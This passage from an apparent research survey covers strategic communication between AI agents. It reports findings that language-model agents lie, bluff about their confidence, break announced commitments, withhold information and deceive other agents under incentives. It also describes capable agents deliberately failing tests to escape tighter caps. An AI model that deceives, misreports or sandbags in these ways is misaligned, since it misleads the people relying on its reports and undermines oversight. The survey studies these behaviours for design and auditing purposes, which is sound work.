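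Yet none of the runs reached full revelation, even when they started from it, because the sender experiments with random messages. Suppose that 10% of messages are random, as might happen early on. The buyer's agent then orders 0.14 after the message that normally means 0.1, because some of those messages come from suppliers with other capacities. A supplier with a capacity of 0.1 does better by sending the message for 0.05, which brings an order of 0.095. So it understates its capacity even though it wants exactly what the buyer wants, and suppliers with high capacity overstate theirs for the same reason. The reports bunch together at both ends of the scale and can stay bunched after most of the experimenting has stopped. If the sender reduces its experimenting very slowly, it nearly always reaches full revelation.

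With a bias, the learner doesn't settle. Calvano and colleagues proved that learning can't converge to any equilibrium once the bias exceeds half the gap between neighboring capacities, which is 0.025 here. For example, the two-cell equilibrium at b = 0.1 splits at 0.3 and leads to orders of 0.15 and 0.65. If suppliers use only two of the available messages, they send the others only in experiments, so each of those messages brings an order of 0.5. A supplier with a capacity of 0.4 wants exactly that order, and it soon discovers that one of these messages gives it a better result than the order of 0.65 it has been getting.

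Suppliers could instead use all the messages, treating several as synonyms. But if the larger suppliers in a cell happen to favor one synonym slightly, the buyer's agent orders slightly more after receiving it. That message then becomes more attractive to the larger suppliers and less attractive to the smaller ones, and the synonyms gradually come to mean different things.

In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the agents' messages followed a cycle that Calvano and colleagues compare to an escalator. Suppliers at the top of the range share one or a few messages, which stay fixed. Below a cutoff, each capacity has almost its own message at any given moment, but suppliers keep switching messages. For example, a supplier with a capacity of 0.1 wants an order of 0.2, so it starts copying the supplier with a capacity of 0.2. If both use the message equally, the buyer's agent cuts its order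 to 0.15. The supplier with 0.2 wants 0.3, so it switches to a higher message. At the bottom of the range, the abandoned message stops indicating any particular capacity and brings an order close to 0.5, until suppliers near the middle start using it and the cycle continues.

Both sides did better on average than in the best equilibrium. In an equilibrium, cells must be wide to stop suppliers from exaggerating. In the cycle, suppliers exaggerate all the time, but the buyer's agent keeps adjusting for it and can interpret most reports almost exactly.

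### Why the two studies differ

The two senders learn in much the same way, so the difference probably lies with the receiver. Condorelli and Furlan's receiver updates what it has learned about a message only when it receives that message. Once the sender has stopped using a message and rarely experiments, the receiver's response to that message hardly changes. In their runs, that response gave the sender no reason to use the message again. Calvano and colleagues' receiver continually recalculates its response to every message, so the sender soon has a reason to return to an abandoned one. Their results also hold for a receiver that learns gradually, as long as it learns much faster than the sender.

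They suspect, but haven't tested, that a receiver that adapts more slowly than the sender would do worse. The sender would be adjusting to outdated responses, and its exaggeration might grow until the messages conveyed nothing. If they are right, a buyer's agent that recalibrates monthly is in a much weaker position than one that recalibrates daily, even under the same protocol.

Calvano and colleagues always give the sender as many messages as there are capacities, and their proof depends on some messages being unused. If a form offered only two labels and suppliers constantly used both, a supplier with a capacity of 0.4 would have no third message to send. By the same reasoning, the two-cell equilibrium should then be stable. That would make reports easier to interpret and audit but would reduce accuracy, because at this bias both sides do better in the cycles than in the equilibrium.

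A designer who isn't sure whether the agents' interests conflict also can't be sure whether slow learning will help. It leads to full revelation when the sender has no bias (b = 0), but eventually lowers the sender's payoff when there is a bias.

### Language models report the state plus their bias

Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested eight language models as senders. Four were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. The others were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B. The prompt gave the model the state, its bias and both sides' payoffs, and asked for one short message. One version of the prompt was neutral, one told the model to maximize its own payoff, and one stressed honesty. They tested each model on the same 200 states at biases of 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12.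 These and some further tests produced 39,569 messages.

The receiver was not another language model but the calibrated one described earlier, a statistical procedure fitted to the recorded messages.

The models typically wrote a single number equal to ω + b, and they did not group states into cells. For example, if a supplier's capacity is 0.4 and its agent's bias is 0.12, the agent writes "0.52". The calibrated receiver learns to subtract 0.12 and recovers the capacity almost exactly.

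Hasani Balyani and colleagues measured how strongly the receiver's action depended on the state using normalized mutual information, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. In the best equilibrium, it falls from 0.53 at a bias of 0.01 to 0.18 at a bias of 0.12. The models' average stayed between 0.82 and 0.96, 1.8 to 4.5 times the equilibrium level. It declined as the bias rose, but only about half as steeply as theory predicts. People also reveal more than equilibrium predicts, though the amount by which they exaggerate varies more.

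How much these messages help the buyer depends on who is reading them. The table compares the outcomes at b = 0.12.

| Sender's messages | Receiver | Receiver's loss | Sender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| State plus bias | Calibrated | 0 | 0.0144 |
| State plus bias | Literal | 0.0144 | 0 |
| The two equilibrium cells | Calibrated | 0.0352 | 0.0496 |

With a literal receiver, the supplier gets its ideal order every time and the buyer bears the whole loss from the conflict. The buyer still loses less than in the best equilibrium, both here and at the other biases tested. But the buyer's loss is b², which exceeds 1/12, the loss from ignoring the messages altogether, once b is above about 0.29.

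The messages alone don't show whether the models were honest. A calibrated receiver can recover the truth from them, which is a reason to call the models honest. But if the number stands for capacity, almost every message with a positive bias is a misreport, and ω + b is exactly what a selfish sender should write to a receiver that takes messages literally. The prompt told the models what the receiver wanted but not how it would interpret a message, so a model that expected to be believed could have produced the same output. The models may also have meant the number as a recommended order, in which case it accurately stated what the sender wanted.

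Each exchange was also a single round, so the models never learned that the receiver was subtracting their bias. If they had, they would have had a reason to add 2b instead of b. It is an open question whether a language model would discover this and start a cycle like the one Calvano and colleagues found.

### What happens when models know the number of cells

The models might have failed to play the equilibrium because they couldn't work it out. To check, Hasani Balyani and colleagues told them that equilibrium divides the states into intervals, called cells, and how many cells the best equilibrium has, but not where the boundaries lie. In a control test, they gave a number of cells that was two too high, for which no equilibrium exists. The ranges reported below cover the four positive biases.

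| Model | States a correct cell when told the right number | States a correct cell when told the wrong number |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84–99% | 9–35% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65–80% | 0–2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27–64% | 0–1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 20–45% | 0–1% |
| The four other models | 0% | 0% |

The reasoning models could be very accurate. At b = 0.04, GPT-5.5's messages changed at 0.180 and 0.512, while the true boundaries are at 0.18 and 0.51. (It missed the boundary at 0.01, but only about two of the 200 states lay below that.)

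The control test makes it harder to tell how the models reached their answers. A model that calculates the equilibrium should find that the stated number is impossible. Only Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes did, and it then went back to the true cells. GPT-5.5 gave labels such as "Interval 9" that matched the wrong number. It may have calculated the equilibrium in the first test, or it may produce a plausible division for any number it is given. The formula for the boundaries is also a textbook result that was probably in the models' training data.

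Using the cells did not help the sender. The hint raised the sender's loss in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias, and it made the messages less informative in 30. This receiver can correct for a steady exaggeration but can't recover the detail that a cell leaves out, so both sides' losses rise, as the table of losses at b = 0.12 shows.

The experiment shows that some models can state the equilibrium cells with a little help, and that none of them adopted those cells without it. It doesn't show whether they would be vague if that earned them more, because being vague cost them money in this experiment.

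### How the measurement went wrong

Hasani Balyani and colleagues had settled their methods in advance, but their first analysis of these messages sorted the models into types that did not exist. The error came from their decoder, a program that turns each message into the action a sensible receiver would take. When a message contained a number, the decoder used that number. For other text, it relied on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the general meaning of a sentence. After the hint, the models often answered with ranges or labels, which the decoder misread.

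Embeddings don't reliably preserve the value of a number written in text, so messages that revealed nearly everything looked like babbling when analyzed with embeddings alone.

A second error affected the count of cells. The method chose the number of cells with the lowest score, which was the total squared error plus a penalty of about 5.3 per cell. The penalty was meant to stop it from finding more cells than the data supported. But the actions all lay between 0 and 1, so adding cells could reduce the squared error by only about 17 in total. A sender that used seven cells perfectly would score 7 × 5.3, or 37, while treating all its messages as a single cell would score no more than 22. The method could therefore never find more than two cells, whatever the sender did.

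Simple checks revealed both errors. Scoring the text of the messages directly, with no decoder, showed which models had named the right cells. Running the cell count on an artificial sender with a known number of cells exposed the faulty penalty. Anyone auditing an agent's reports could run similar checks before trusting a more elaborate measure. The problem may also affect working systems, since a buyer's agent that compares messages by their embeddings could miss the one figure that matters.

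A decoder may not be necessary when both the report and the action are numbers. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) uses language models to rerun an experiment in which a manufacturer reports a private demand forecast to a supplier, which then chooses its capacity. It measures how closely the reports follow the true forecasts and how closely the capacities follow the reports. With both measures, an auditor can distinguish a sender that exaggerates from a receiver that ignores good information.

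### Ability and inclination

An agent may be able to mislead another agent without being inclined to. Tests that tell a model to deceive measure its ability, while tests that only give it a reason to deceive measure its inclination. In *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions*, Pham (2025) ran both kinds of test on four older models, with another language model as the receiver. The sender, playing a restaurant consultant, knew that a tourist wanted authentic food, but it could earn a 20% commission by recommending a commercialized restaurant.

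Most of the models deceived the tourist almost every time when the prompt told them to. Without that instruction, their behavior varied with the model and with how far the tourist trusted the consultant. Three of the four models recommended the wrong restaurant in most trials when the tourist trusted them fully and both could see past consultations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 85% of trials. When models tried to mislead the tourist, they usually succeeded.

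Pham describes this as a cheap-talk game with squared-error payoffs, but the story fits those payoffs only loosely, because the commission comes from the restaurant coded as 0, while a positive bias in the formula would push the sender toward 1. The receiver matters more for comparison. A tourist told to trust the consultant is close to a literal receiver, so the consultant gains by misleading it. In Hasani Balyani and colleagues' test, the receiver corrected for any steady exaggeration.

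A model could also give a wrong recommendation because it misunderstood the facts. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) rules this out for the main claim at issue. Its 18 models include GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, three of the reasoning models that played the cheap-talk game. Each model acts as a customer-service agent in cases such as a disputed refund. Before the conversation, the model is asked a neutral question to check that it knows what the company owes the customer. In one condition, the company gives the agent a business reason to deny the claim but doesn't tell it to lie. In another, the company explicitly tells it to deny the claim and make up an explanation.

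Some models rarely made false claims when the business incentive was their only reason to, while others made them in several kinds of case. An explicit instruction to lie raised the rate substantially for most models, so many of them were able to deceive much more often than they were inclined to. Fine-tuning for honesty reduced false claims under the business incentive, and none of the rewards that favored the company increased them by more than chance variation.

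Most of the models in the cheap-talk test now have successors, and the evidence on newer models comes from different games. In *Four Bridges* (2026), a group of agents chooses among rooms, and only one agent knows which room is deadly. That agent behaved deceptively in 6% of runs when it was GPT-5.6 Terra and in every run when it was Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 or Grok 4.6. Rates also varied widely among models from the same developer, from 59% to 100% for Claude and from 6% to 90% for GPT. A buyer's agent can therefore infer little about how a supplier's model will report from knowing only which company made it.

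The models deceived other agents in different ways. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 mostly suggested the deadly room to another agent, while Grok 4.6 mostly kept quiet or endorsed a plan that would send someone there. A message format that checks statements for accuracy might catch the suggestions, but it can't detect deception by silence.

The informed agent's honesty often made little difference to whether the others entered the deadly room. At least one uninformed agent entered it in 94% of all runs, and the rate was similar for every type of behavior by the informed agent, honest or deceptive, except disclosure.

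## Does the format change how much AI agents misreport?

Hasani Balyani and colleagues let their models write any message, so the finding that models add their bias when reporting the state comes from free text alone. People reported more accurately in typed text than with a slider, and AI agents might also respond to the format. But few experiments change what an AI agent may say while keeping its payoffs the same. Most change the prompt, the game or the agents' goals, and several measure cooperation rather than honesty.

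### Two labels and a fee for every hire

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies an AI agent that reports its confidence before a user decides whether to hire it for a task. The agent earns a fee of 0.10 whenever the user hires it, even if it then fails. It succeeds at 85% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones. It knows whether the task is easy or hard, but it can report only "0.85" or "0.15".

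A completed task is worth 1 to the user, and doing it herself takes 0.50 in effort, which leaves her with 0.50. Hiring the agent leaves her with 0.75 on average if the task is easy and 0.05 if it is hard. She therefore hires the agent only if she thinks its chance of success is above 60%.

The game lasts two rounds. Some agents always report honestly, while strategic agents report whatever earns them the most fees. The user doesn't know which kind of agent she has or how often its tasks are easy, and she must hire it to see whether it succeeds.

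Honest reporting by strategic agents is not an equilibrium. In the last round, they have no reason to protect their reputation, so they claim a 0.85 chance of success whenever that gets them the fee. In the first round, if the user expects every agent to be honest, an agent with a hard task can claim 0.85, collect the fee and keep its reputation for honesty. The user takes the claim as proof that the task is easy, and treats a failure as one of the 15% that go wrong anyway. A failure makes the user doubt an agent's honesty only if the user already expects some bluffing.

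Arghal and colleagues put gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in the agent's role. The prompt gave the model its true chance of success, so misreports could not come from the model misjudging its own ability. Across 100 combinations of the user's beliefs and the weight on each round, the model reported high confidence on 56% of hard tasks and 98% of easy ones.

When equilibrium required a bluff on every hard task, the model bluffed on 72% of them. Pessimism about being hired seems to explain much of this restraint. When the user would certainly have hired the model after a high report, the model put the chance of that at 68% on average. The prompt had also told the model that it was a strategic agent, so the 56% measures how it plays that role, not how often it would bluff unprompted.

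The user loses 0.45 on average from each successful bluff and gains 0.25 from each correct hire. If half of all tasks are easy and every agent behaves like this model, tasks rated at 0.85 succeed 59.6% of the time. That is just under the 60% she needs to break even on hiring, so she would do slightly better to ignore the agent.

Over all the cases, a user who took the reports at face value lost 68% of the gains from trade, meaning what an honest agent would have added to her payoff. A user who knew exactly how the model reported would still have lost about 48%, partly because of the format. If a model adds 0.12 to a number, a user who knows this can subtract it. But when the model had only two labels, it gave "0.85" to nearly all the easy tasks and more than half of the hard ones, so the user couldn't tell from that label whether a task was easy or hard.

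### The same two labels under different prompts

Arghal and colleagues ran the game with six prompts, keeping the model, the payoffs and the two labels fixed. The table gives the results for five of the prompts.

| What the prompt contained besides the payoffs | Hard tasks reported as "0.85" |
|---|---|
| Only the agent sees the difficulty, and a strategic agent need not tell the truth | 86% |
| The same, and the user is rational | 83% |
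| The same, and the model must also estimate its chance of getting hired | 71% |
| The user is rational, and the model must think through the effects on both rounds | 62% |
| The same, but the model must state the payoff it expects from each report in each round | 56% |

The sixth prompt gave only the payoffs. With this prompt, the model often acted as if a dishonest agent had to state the opposite of the truth, and it underrated itself on easy tasks. Arghal and colleagues attribute this behavior to the missing description of the user and report no bluffing rate for this prompt.

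Changing only the wording changed the bluffing rate by 30 percentage points. In 20 matched situations, asking the model to estimate its chance of getting hired lowered the bluffing rate by 21 points, while telling it that the user was rational made almost no difference.

The naive user's loss ranged from 68% to 85% of the gains from trade and was lowest under the last prompt in the table. The loss depended more on how much information the reports carried than on how many were false, and it fell steadily as that information rose from 0.363 to 0.486 bits. A choice between two labels can carry at most 1 bit.

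Prompts that mention deception can also change what agents report. *Evolving Deception* (2026) compares bidding agents whose prompt permits deception with agents whose prompt doesn't mention it. Permission raised a measure of deception density from 0.36 to 0.62, but one group of strong bidders won less often (66% with permission, 80% without).

A new format usually needs new instructions, so an experiment that compares formats can easily measure the effect of the instructions instead.

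### A continuous scale for confidence

In a second experiment, Arghal and colleagues let the model report any confidence from 0 to 1. It answered multiple-choice mathematics questions, once when simply asked for its confidence and once inside the game.

| | Asked plainly | Inside the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Share of answers that were right | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Confidence when right minus confidence when wrong | 0.285 | 0.139 |
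| Reports that were multiples of 0.1 | 10% | 94% |

The gap between confidence and accuracy doubled, partly because the model answered less accurately inside the game. The experiment doesn't show why its accuracy fell. The reports also became coarser, so a finer scale doesn't guarantee finer reports. The model could have chosen any number, but more than half of its reports in the game were exactly 1.

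The two experiments come close to comparing a two-label format with a scale. On the scale, count it as a bluff if the model reports at least 0.6 on a hard question, meaning one where its plain confidence is below 0.6. When the prompt told the model to think through both rounds, it bluffed on 65% of hard questions with the scale and 62% of hard tasks with two labels. When the prompt asked for expected payoffs, the rates were 81% and 56%. But the model had to estimate its own chance of success in one experiment and was told it in the other, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the scale.

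### Promises about what the agent will do

Other experiments test whether a model does what it has announced, so what it may misreport is its own intention. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in six games, each played once. They told each model in the prompt what it had supposedly announced and what the other players had announced, then asked what it would do. The models broke the announcement in 56.6% of cases.

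In this design the experimenters choose the model's statement, so the model never chooses to make a false one. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the same six games but let the models write their own announcements. Groups of five agents played ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the others and then chose what to do. The table shows how often agents broke their announcements when all five were the same model. For comparison, the third column gives the nine models' average rate in groups of five when announcements were assigned.

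| Game | Options | Assigned, nine models | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma: order a cheap or expensive dish and split the bill | 2 | 52% | 97% | 27% | 98% |
| El Farol Bar: go to a bar that is fun only if fewer than half go | 2 | 67% | 49% | 37% | 99% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma: give up a small gain, or all may lose | 2 | 41% | 29% | 62% | 66% |
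| Tragedy of the Commons: catch fish from a lake that can collapse | 6 | 69% | 74% | 54% | 10% |
| Public Goods: pay into a shared pool | 6 | 54% | 26% | 20% | 88% |
| Weakest Link: choose an effort when the lowest effort sets the reward | 6 | 60% | 15% | 0% | 25% |

No model was consistently honest or dishonest. The games differ in their payoffs as well as in the number of options, so these misreporting rates can't isolate the effect of having more options.

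The share of announcements an agent breaks also depends on how many options it has. When announcements were assigned, GPT-5 broke 50% of them in the Diner's Dilemma and 83% in the Public Goods game. An agent that simply maximizes its own payoff would produce the same figures, so the difference need not mean that a longer menu leads to more dishonesty. Such an agent always orders the expensive dish, which contradicts one of the two possible announcements, and always pays nothing into the pool, which contradicts five of the six. With k equally common announcements, an agent that always takes the same action breaks (k − 1)/k of them.

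Agents can also misreport at similar rates while behaving in opposite ways. In the Diner's Dilemma, each diner earns 3 if all order cheap dishes and 2 if all order expensive ones. The GPT and Llama agents both broke nearly all their announcements. The GPT agents announced "cheap" but ordered expensive dishes, earning 2.00 each, while the Llama agents announced "expensive" but ordered cheap dishes, earning 2.99 each.

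Claude's agents broke every announcement in the first round of that game but only 6% in the second. They kept ordering expensive dishes and earning about 2.00 but now mostly announced that they would, so the drop doesn't mean they had become more cooperative.

In the conditions with the most broken promises, more than 90% of the broken promises contradicted a private plan that the model had already written. In the one-shot study, most models usually broke the announcement without acknowledging it in their explanations. This is weak evidence that they were unaware of breaking it, because the prompt asked only for brief reasoning about an announcement they hadn't written.

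### Models respond differently to the same announcement

Shi and colleagues also tested groups that mixed models. In the Diner's Dilemma, a single Llama agent that announced first among four GPT agents earned 0.82 per round, while the GPT agents earned 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62. The gap appeared in the first round and had not closed after ten. Llama did worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else.

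Shi and colleagues conclude that Llama treats announcements as commitments, which would make it close to a literal receiver, while GPT and Claude treat them as cheap talk. But Llama may simply be more willing to cooperate. With five diners, the expensive dish earns an agent 3.80 more than the cheap one whatever the others order, so a selfish agent has no reason to order the cheap dish even if it believes the others will. In all-Llama groups, the agents also ordered cheap dishes even after hearing each other announce "expensive".

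The gap also reversed when two Llama agents joined three GPT agents, with Llama earning 4.38 and GPT 1.53. To learn how a model interprets announcements, an experimenter would have to change only the announcement and check whether the model's action changes.

Defining "cheap" in a protocol doesn't determine how another company's model will respond to it. The gaps between models were much smaller in games where one agent's cooperation doesn't directly benefit the others, such as Weakest Link.

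### When agents say nothing

An agent that must announce an action can mislead only by announcing the wrong one. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues let agents stay silent. The agents, all running GPT-5.4, gathered resources in a simulated settlement and talked freely. No prompt mentioned deception or strategy. Groups had shared, competing or mixed goals.

Deception appeared in 28.65% of messages among agents with shared goals, 21.65% among competitors and 19.31% in mixed groups. The competitors withdrew from conversation and hoarded resources, and the rates cover only messages that were sent, so their lower rate doesn't show that competition made agents more honest.

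For example, suppose two suppliers' agents each have low capacity on 20 days. The first reports every day and overstates its capacity on 6 of them, so 30% of its messages are false. The second reports on 5 days, overstates once and says nothing on the other 15. Only 20% of its messages are false, but it withholds the truth on 16 of the 20 days.

Silence can deceive under Sobel's definition if a truthful report would have given the buyer's agent a more accurate belief. The buyer's agent can protect itself by treating silence as a sign of low capacity, as with a missing inventory record.

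In the simulation, when agents had competing goals, rounds with planned deception outnumbered rounds with impulsive deception by about four to one. When agents shared goals, the ratio was roughly reversed. In 61% to 93% of the rounds with planned deception, agents sent no deceptive message because they planned to withhold something.

Other studies find that agents mislead without making a false statement. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) analyzed 1,100 games of Among Us, in which impostors hide among a crew, and found more equivocation than outright lying. The players in *Age of LLM* (2026), a war game between two models, acknowledged military production about 41% of the time but building a missile silo only 14% of the time. Some of these omissions may be forgetfulness, because the players didn't have to send a message.

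*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) avoids part of the counting problem by sorting agents' comments in a prediction market into those that reveal the agent's private information, those that withhold it and those that state the opposite. Telling agents to be strategic had no robust effect on their communication, but telling them about the experiment changed it.

A required field would turn some omissions into statements that an auditor can check, because an agent that would have stayed silent has to either tell the truth or lie. The number of lies might then rise even though the buyer learns more. A comparison between a form and free text therefore has to count every time the agent knew something relevant, whether or not it sent a message.

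### Experiments on coordination

The cleanest experiments on message format don't measure honesty. *When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents in four games with fixed payoffs. The agents could exchange English messages, lists of ten numbers or nothing, and in some versions the numbers were random. Changing the message type often changed how much the agents cooperated, but whether cooperation rose or fell depended on the model and the game.

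In one-shot games, each agent's actions depended on the numbers the other agent wrote but not on random numbers from outside, so the agents' numbers had some influence. But the numbers had no agreed meaning, so they couldn't be true or false.

In *SIGN*, Zhang and Woisetschläger (2026) compared free text with a fixed template in a game where 12 agents try to settle on a common name. When the agents remembered their last five exchanges, agreement was 61% with the template and 28% with free text. The paper also reports a 5.8-fold improvement, but that figure compares agents with a memory to agents without one. They ran each setting only three times, on one small model. The agents all wanted to agree, so they had no reason to misreport.

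El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, limited which messages each agent could see in a four-player Stag Hunt. Players who hunted the stag earned 10 each if all four did so and nothing otherwise, while a player who hunted a hare always earned 3. The table shows the share of rounds in which all four hunted the stag.

| Messages each agent sees | Prompt describes the limits | Prompt doesn't |
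|---|---|---|
| All | 70% | 100% |
| Two neighbors' | 5% | 100% |
| Only the central agent's (which sees all) | 0% | 80% |

El Mir and colleagues attribute the collapse to agents' suspicion about messages they know they can't see. That may be right, but the second version of the prompt also left out the number of players. Cooperation rose by 30 points even when every agent could see every message, so the wording itself had an effect.

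Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, turned messages on or off in four repeated games with fixed payoffs. Four small models changed their action between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% with them. Cooperation and average payoffs also rose with messages. None of these results measures truthfulness. For example, a supplier's agent could act consistently by overstating its capacity every day.

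### The missing experiment

None of these experiments changes only the permitted messages and then measures whether agents tell the truth.

| Experiment | What varied | Same payoffs? | Measures truthfulness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence reports | Wording of the prompt | Yes | Yes |
| Promises in six games | Game and number of options | No | Yes |
| Free talk in a settlement | Agents' goals | No | Yes |
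| English, numbers or no messages | Type of message | Yes | No |
| Naming game | Template or free text | Yes | No |
| Stag Hunt | Who sees messages, and the prompt | Yes | No |
| Messages on or off | Whether agents could talk | Yes | No |

The missing experiment would give the same models the running example with a fixed bias, such as 0.08, and change only the number of permitted messages and the boundaries between them. The prompt would state how the receiver responds, since a model may report differently if it expects the receiver to discount its message rather than believe it. The experiment would test each format with several prompt wordings, because wording has large effects.

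The first receiver would take reports literally and order the midpoint of the reported label, or the exact number if the format allows one. The next table shows what three kinds of sender would do. An honest sender reports its true capacity. A strategic sender picks the message that brings the order closest to the sender's ideal. A habitual sender adds 0.08 to its capacity and reports the label that contains the result, or the number itself.

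| Format | False reports, strategic | False reports, habitual | Receiver's loss, honest | Receiver's loss, strategic | Receiver's loss, habitual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two labels split at 0.5 | 8% | 8% | 0.0208 | 0.0240 | 0.0240 |
| Two labels split at 0.34 | 0% | 8% | 0.0272 | 0.0272 | 0.0368 |
| Six equal labels | 40% | 40% | 0.0023 | 0.0076 | 0.0076 |
| Any number up to 1.1 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.0064 | 0.0064 |

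The strategic sender differs from the habitual one only in its split at 0.34. When capacity is between 0.26 and 0.34, the habitual sender says "high" and the strategic one says "low". If an experimenter drew 200 capacities at random, only about 16 would fall in that range, so the test should sample it more heavily.

The second receiver, a calibrated one, would recalculate its orders after each batch of reports, and the sender would see the new orders. With two labels split at 0.5, a strategic sender's false reports would then rise from 8% toward 16%, as in the earlier example of drifting labels, while a habitual sender's would stay at 8%. Another version of each format could let the sender decline to answer, to measure how often requiring an answer replaces lies with truth and how often it replaces omissions with lies.

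The results would affect which format to choose. The split at 0.34 is recommended in equilibrium theory because it gives a strategic sender no reason to misreport. But if language models exaggerate by habit, moving the boundary from 0.5 to 0.34 would leave the number of false reports unchanged and raise a literal receiver's loss by half. In that case, a number field read by a calibrated receiver would be better.

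## What a designer must know and be able to enforce

Every remedy described so far needs an estimate of b, and most also need someone to follow a rule they would later like to break. The table gives the receiver's loss under four arrangements when the estimate is exact and everyone follows the rules.

| Arrangement | b = 0.04 | b = 0.08 | b = 0.12 | b = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direct message, best equilibrium | 0.0132 | 0.0263 | 0.0352 | 0.0833 |
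| Best mediator | 0.0128 | 0.0245 | 0.0352 | 0.0700 |
| Supplier orders freely up to a cap of 1 − b | 0.0015 | 0.0057 | 0.0121 | 0.0540 |
| Supplier's agent sees only which of several equal cells it is in | 0.0006 | 0.0023 | 0.0052 | 0.0833 |

The mediator and cap figures follow from Goltsman and colleagues' results. The last row is the kind of arrangement Ivanov studied, with as many equal cells as honest reporting allows (12, 6, 4 and 1).

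For any bias b up to 1/4, the buyer does best if the supplier's agent knows less. Above 1/4, limiting what the agent knows achieves nothing, because honest reporting needs the two orders to be at least 2b apart, and any way of sorting the capacities into two groups leaves the groups' averages at most 1/2 apart. A cap still helps above 1/4. A mediator helps a little at b = 0.3, but at the three smaller biases it saves the buyer at most 0.0018.

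### If the estimate is wrong

Suppose a designer builds each arrangement for a bias of 0.08, but the true bias is 0.12. The third column below assumes the buyer's agent keeps acting as the design intends. The fourth gives the loss in an equilibrium, where the buyer's agent has also adjusted if it is free to.

| Arrangement built for b = 0.08 | Loss if b is 0.08 | Loss at 0.12, buyer acts as intended | Loss at 0.12 in equilibrium | Loss with the right design for 0.12 |
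|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two labels split at 0.34 | 0.0272 | 0.0312 | 0.0352 | 0.0352 |
| Mediator | 0.0245 | 0.0294 | 0.0353 | 0.0352 |
| Cap at 0.92 | 0.0057 | 0.0123 | 0.0123 | 0.0121 |
| Six observed cells | 0.0023 | 0.0255 | 0.0139 | 0.0052 |

The labels stay fairly accurate. A buyer's agent that takes them literally orders 0.17 or 0.67, so a supplier prefers to report "high" when its ideal order is above 0.42, which now means a capacity above 0.30. Only suppliers with capacities between 0.30 and 0.34 mislead the agent. If the agent recalibrates, the capacity above which suppliers report "high" gradually falls to 0.26, 8% of reports become false, and the buyer loses more than it did when its agent took the labels literally.

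The mediator built for a bias of 0.08 recommends an order of 0.08, 0.224 or 0.688. At the higher bias, some suppliers just below each dividing line overstate their capacity. The average capacity when the mediator recommends 0.224 is then only 0.184, so the buyer's agent would rather order 0.184. Whether the agent is willing to follow the recommendation therefore depends on whether the designer has the correct value for the bias.

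The mistake barely affects the cap, and the buyer's loss stays well below what it would be with the labels or the mediator. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, study an AI agent that knows the state and acts for a person, with the same losses as in the running example. They give the loss for any cap and bias. If the designer estimates the bias at b̂ and sets the cap at 1 − b̂, their formula implies an extra loss of

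(b − b̂)²(2b + b̂)/3,

as long as the true bias is no higher than the cap. Because the error enters as a square, mistaking 0.12 for 0.08 adds less than 0.0002.

Six observed cells give the lowest loss when the estimate is right, but they leave very little margin for error. The supplier's agent reports honestly only up to a bias of 1/12 (about 0.083). At a bias of 0.10, it reports one cell too high from every cell except the top one. Everyone in a cell has the same information and therefore the same incentive, so they all start to misreport at once. The loss of a receiver that takes reports literally jumps from 0.0023 to 0.0255.

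A calibrated receiver recovers part of this. In the best equilibrium, the agent reveals whether capacity is in the lowest sixth, the next third or the top half, and the loss is 0.0139, still well below the 0.0352 from direct talk with a fully informed sender.

A cautious designer can avoid the problem by using fewer cells. Four cells keep the agent honest for any bias up to 0.125, and the loss is 0.0052 throughout that range. The designer then needs to know only an upper limit on the bias.

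### If the bias is unknown or varies

Sometimes the designer knows only how biases are distributed across suppliers. Bergemann and colleagues prove that the best cap is then

1 − √(average of b²),

provided that no possible bias is above the cap. Suppose half of all suppliers have a bias of 0.04 and half have a bias of 0.12. The best cap is 0.911 and the loss is 0.0069. If the designer could see each supplier's bias and set a separate cap, the loss would be 0.0068, so there is little reason to pay for that information.

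Asking each supplier how biased it is doesn't help either. The buyer wants to set a lower cap for more biased suppliers, so those suppliers would claim to be less biased to get a higher one. Bergemann and colleagues show that a single cap does at least as well as any menu of permitted orders from which suppliers would choose honestly.

A designer that can't learn an agent's bias by asking can sometimes learn it by testing the agent's ability. Bergemann and colleagues consider agents that can hide a capability but can't fake one. If more capable agents are less biased, the designer can give a looser cap to those that pass a harder test, and does as well as if it knew each agent's bias. If more capable agents are more biased, the designer would want to give them tighter caps, but they would then fail the test on purpose, so the designer gains nothing from testing.

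Uncertainty about the bias can even reduce the loss when the average bias is large. With the best cap, the loss is 0.0747 when the bias is known to be 0.4, and 0.0726 when it is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.5. The cap limits the harm from the more biased agent, while the less biased one makes good choices below it.

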